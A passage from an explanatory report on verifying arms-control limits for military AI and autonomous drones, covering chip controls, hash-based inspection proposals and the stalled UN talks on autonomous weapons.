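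The bill had not passed by July, when an article on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) said it would probably go into the Senate's annual defence bill.

Other proposals would limit what a chip can do as well as where it can be. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) describes chips that need a renewed licence to keep working at full speed, so that a smuggled one would eventually become much less useful. Attackers would have a strong reason to target this mechanism, because forging or blocking the licences might let them disable an ally's data centres. Foreign buyers who resented the June order would also be unlikely to welcome built-in controls that could limit their chips.

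For military AI, the greater weakness is that small vision models like those in Russia's drones can run without these chips and be retrained on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

### Why software is hard to cover in a treaty

Under New START, the nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases and count the warheads on a missile. The hosts put covers over the warheads first, so the inspectors learned the number without seeing the design. Satellites could also count silos and bombers.

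Suppose two countries agree to have no more than 1,000 drones that choose their own targets. An inspector who counts 1,000 such drones on Monday learns very little, because the army could load the same software onto 20,000 others by Tuesday. Counting copies of the software would not help either, because they could be on any computer in the country.

The inspector would also struggle to tell which drones an agreement covers. A drone that inspects power lines and one that attacks fuel tanks can have the same camera, computer and vision model, and differ only in the images used in the last stage of the model's training. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest for technologies like this, which look the same in civilian and military use and are found throughout an economy. Inspectors would need access to almost every part of the economy, which no government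 wants to give a rival.

Inspecting the software would settle some of these questions, but it would reveal too much. An inspector who can examine a drone's vision model can look for patterns that fool it. Unlike a missile, which remains dangerous after the other side has counted it, a model may become unreliable once the other side has studied it.

### Proposals for verification

Some researchers have looked for a digital equivalent of the cover on the warhead. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. A country could register the hash of each weapon's approved software, and inspectors could then pick drones at random and check that the codes match. This would show them that the software had not changed, without revealing how it works. They would still need some reason to believe that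 the approved version obeyed the treaty and that the drone was reporting its real hash.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, apply the idea to records of attacks. An army would save the video, the operator's commands and other data from each attack, and deposit only a hash of them with an international body. If another country later claimed that a machine had chosen the target by itself, the army could show the records and use the hash to prove that it had not changed them since. This would work best for a government that wanted to clear its name, since one with something to hide could say that the records were lost, or stage an operator's approval for every attack.

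For the largest models, Shavit (2023) proposes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that AI chips occasionally save a hash of the weights they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce the training run that each hash came from and repeat parts of it. If one chip in a hundred was doing forbidden work, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so the scheme depends on a good record of who has bought them. It would also miss the small models in drones.

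Physical features, such as the antenna that the drone at Zaporizhzhia lacked, may be easier to agree on. If every attack drone had to have a working radio link, inspectors could check the hardware. But a link does not prove that anyone used it, and armies are removing links because the enemy jams them.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN secretary-general had asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly for more talks on the subject, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

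The experts who meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had the narrower task of agreeing on the elements of a possible agreement and reporting to a conference of the convention's members in November 2026. Their instructions left open whether the result would be binding, so even if the experts had agreed on every element, governments would still have had to negotiate the treaty afterwards.

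They also work by consensus, so any one country can block a text. Both Russia and the United States have resisted a binding treaty. Other countries could write one without them, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions, and such a treaty might stigmatize the weapons. But it would not bind the countries building most of these weapons. Its members would also still have to decide how to inspect a drone whose software can be changed overnight.
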